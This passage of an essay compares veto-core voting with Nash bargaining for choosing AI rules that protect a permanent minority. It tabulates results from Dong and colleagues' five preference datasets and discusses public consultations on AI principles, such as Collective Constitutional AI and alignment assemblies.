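Only Y remains. The weighted Nash solution also chose Y when both groups liked it nearly as much as their favourite. The veto core selects Y without requiring a default, a measure of how much better one rule is than another, or a comparison of the two groups' gains. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument that only bargaining can protect a permanent minority.

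However, the veto core is less sensitive than a bargain to the strength of preferences. If both groups barely tolerated Y, the Nash solution might switch to X, but the veto core would still select Y as long as both accepted it.

The veto core can also give a strange result when people accept few rules. If each group accepts only its favourite, the 40 can still block X and the 60 can still block Z. Neither group is large enough to block Y as well, so the veto core leaves Y, which nobody accepts. The approval-weighted version, in which blocking power grows as approval falls, removes Y too, leaving no rule. A regulator would then need a fallback, which raises the problem of the default again.

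Near-duplicates can weaken the minority's veto. Suppose the regulator lists three versions of X alongside Y and Z, and the 40 rank all three below Y. Three of the five options are no better for them than the version of X they dislike least, so they would need more than 60 per cent of the population to block it, and it survives. Dong and colleagues' combined method would still choose Y here, because when some options are acceptable to everyone, it keeps only those. That protection would disappear if one person rejected Y.

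### What the five datasets show

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on five sets of preferences. Only some of the sets concern AI, and people did not always state their preferences directly.

- **CoVal** has people's rankings of four AI-generated responses to ethical prompts. Annotators could also flag responses as unacceptable.
- **Moral Machine** comes from a website that posed dilemmas about self-driving cars. The voters are statistical models of 137 countries, and the options are 100 randomly generated policies.
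- **Kidney exchange** uses the priorities of 301 people to rank 100 simulated patients.

The other two contain surveys from political elections and computer-generated preferences.

| Dataset | Cases | Some option is acceptable to everyone | Majority approval lets through an option a minority could block | Veto core lets through an option most people reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 175 | 50 | 52 |
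| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Kidney exchange | 60 | 0 | 37 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 0 | 115 | 347 |

The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any dataset, as the theorems guarantee. The other methods' failures are more informative because they show that minority protection and majority support conflict in realistic cases as well as invented ones.

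Using utilities did not solve the problem. One tested method accepts an option if its average utility is above people's average threshold for acceptance. In 12 of the CoVal cases and 27 of the 60 kidney cases, it accepted options that a minority could have blocked. Because this method adds utilities, the result is evidence against sums but does not directly test the Nash product.

The CoVal result is the most relevant to AI. In 55 per cent of cases, there was a response that no annotator flagged, even though Dong and colleagues had left out every prompt where nobody flagged anything. This suggests that a good response can often avoid the conflict. But flagging was optional, so an annotator who didn't flag a response may not have consented to it.

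The Moral Machine result looks even more encouraging, because every case had a policy that all 137 countries accepted. But the researchers inferred what each country would accept from its estimated preferences. Treating a country as a single voter also hides the disagreement among its people, which a regulator choosing a rule for one country would face.

Dong and colleagues don't report how often majorities cycle. One of their methods retains every option that could be part of a cycle at the top of the ranking. In the kidney data, it usually retained only about one patient in 100, so long cycles at the top must have been uncommon. But the method ignores how people rank the options they accept, so it could miss some ordinary majority cycles.

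### Public votes on AI principles

Preferences about responses are a poor guide to preferences about rules. Someone may like an AI's answer to her own question about a rash but still want a rule that makes everyone wait for a clinician. There are also far fewer rules than responses to choose from, so the results about cycles in a growing pool of responses have little bearing on a choice between X, Y and Z.

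Some developers and campaigners have begun to consult the public about AI rules. Halpern and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write the principles for a language model. Bachmann and colleagues mention "alignment assemblies", deliberative meetings that the Collective Intelligence Project has tested. Bachmann and colleagues think consultations will usually need some deliberation, because most of the people affected are not experts in machine learning.

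To test Riker's claims by looking for cycles or single-peaked preferences, such exercises need the same people to rank at least three competing rules. If people only agree or disagree with each principle, two principles may each win 70 per cent support and nobody will know which of them most people prefer. To test Dryzek and List's claim as well, organisers would need rankings from before and after the discussion, as in the deliberative polls on energy and local taxes. Neither Halpern and colleagues nor Bachmann and colleagues report data of this kind for AI principles.

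There is also little evidence comparing voting with bargaining. Dong and colleagues compare seven methods, but none is a bargaining solution. *Bargaining Over Bias* did test bargaining, but with simulated stakeholders. Researchers could test the two directly by asking people to rank X, Y and Z and report their gains from each. They could then give some participants the rule chosen by a vote and others the rule chosen by a bargaining formula, and compare how willing the losers in each group were to accept it. Participants would have to be told beforehand that their answers would count, since people have little reason to exaggerate in a survey that changes nothing.
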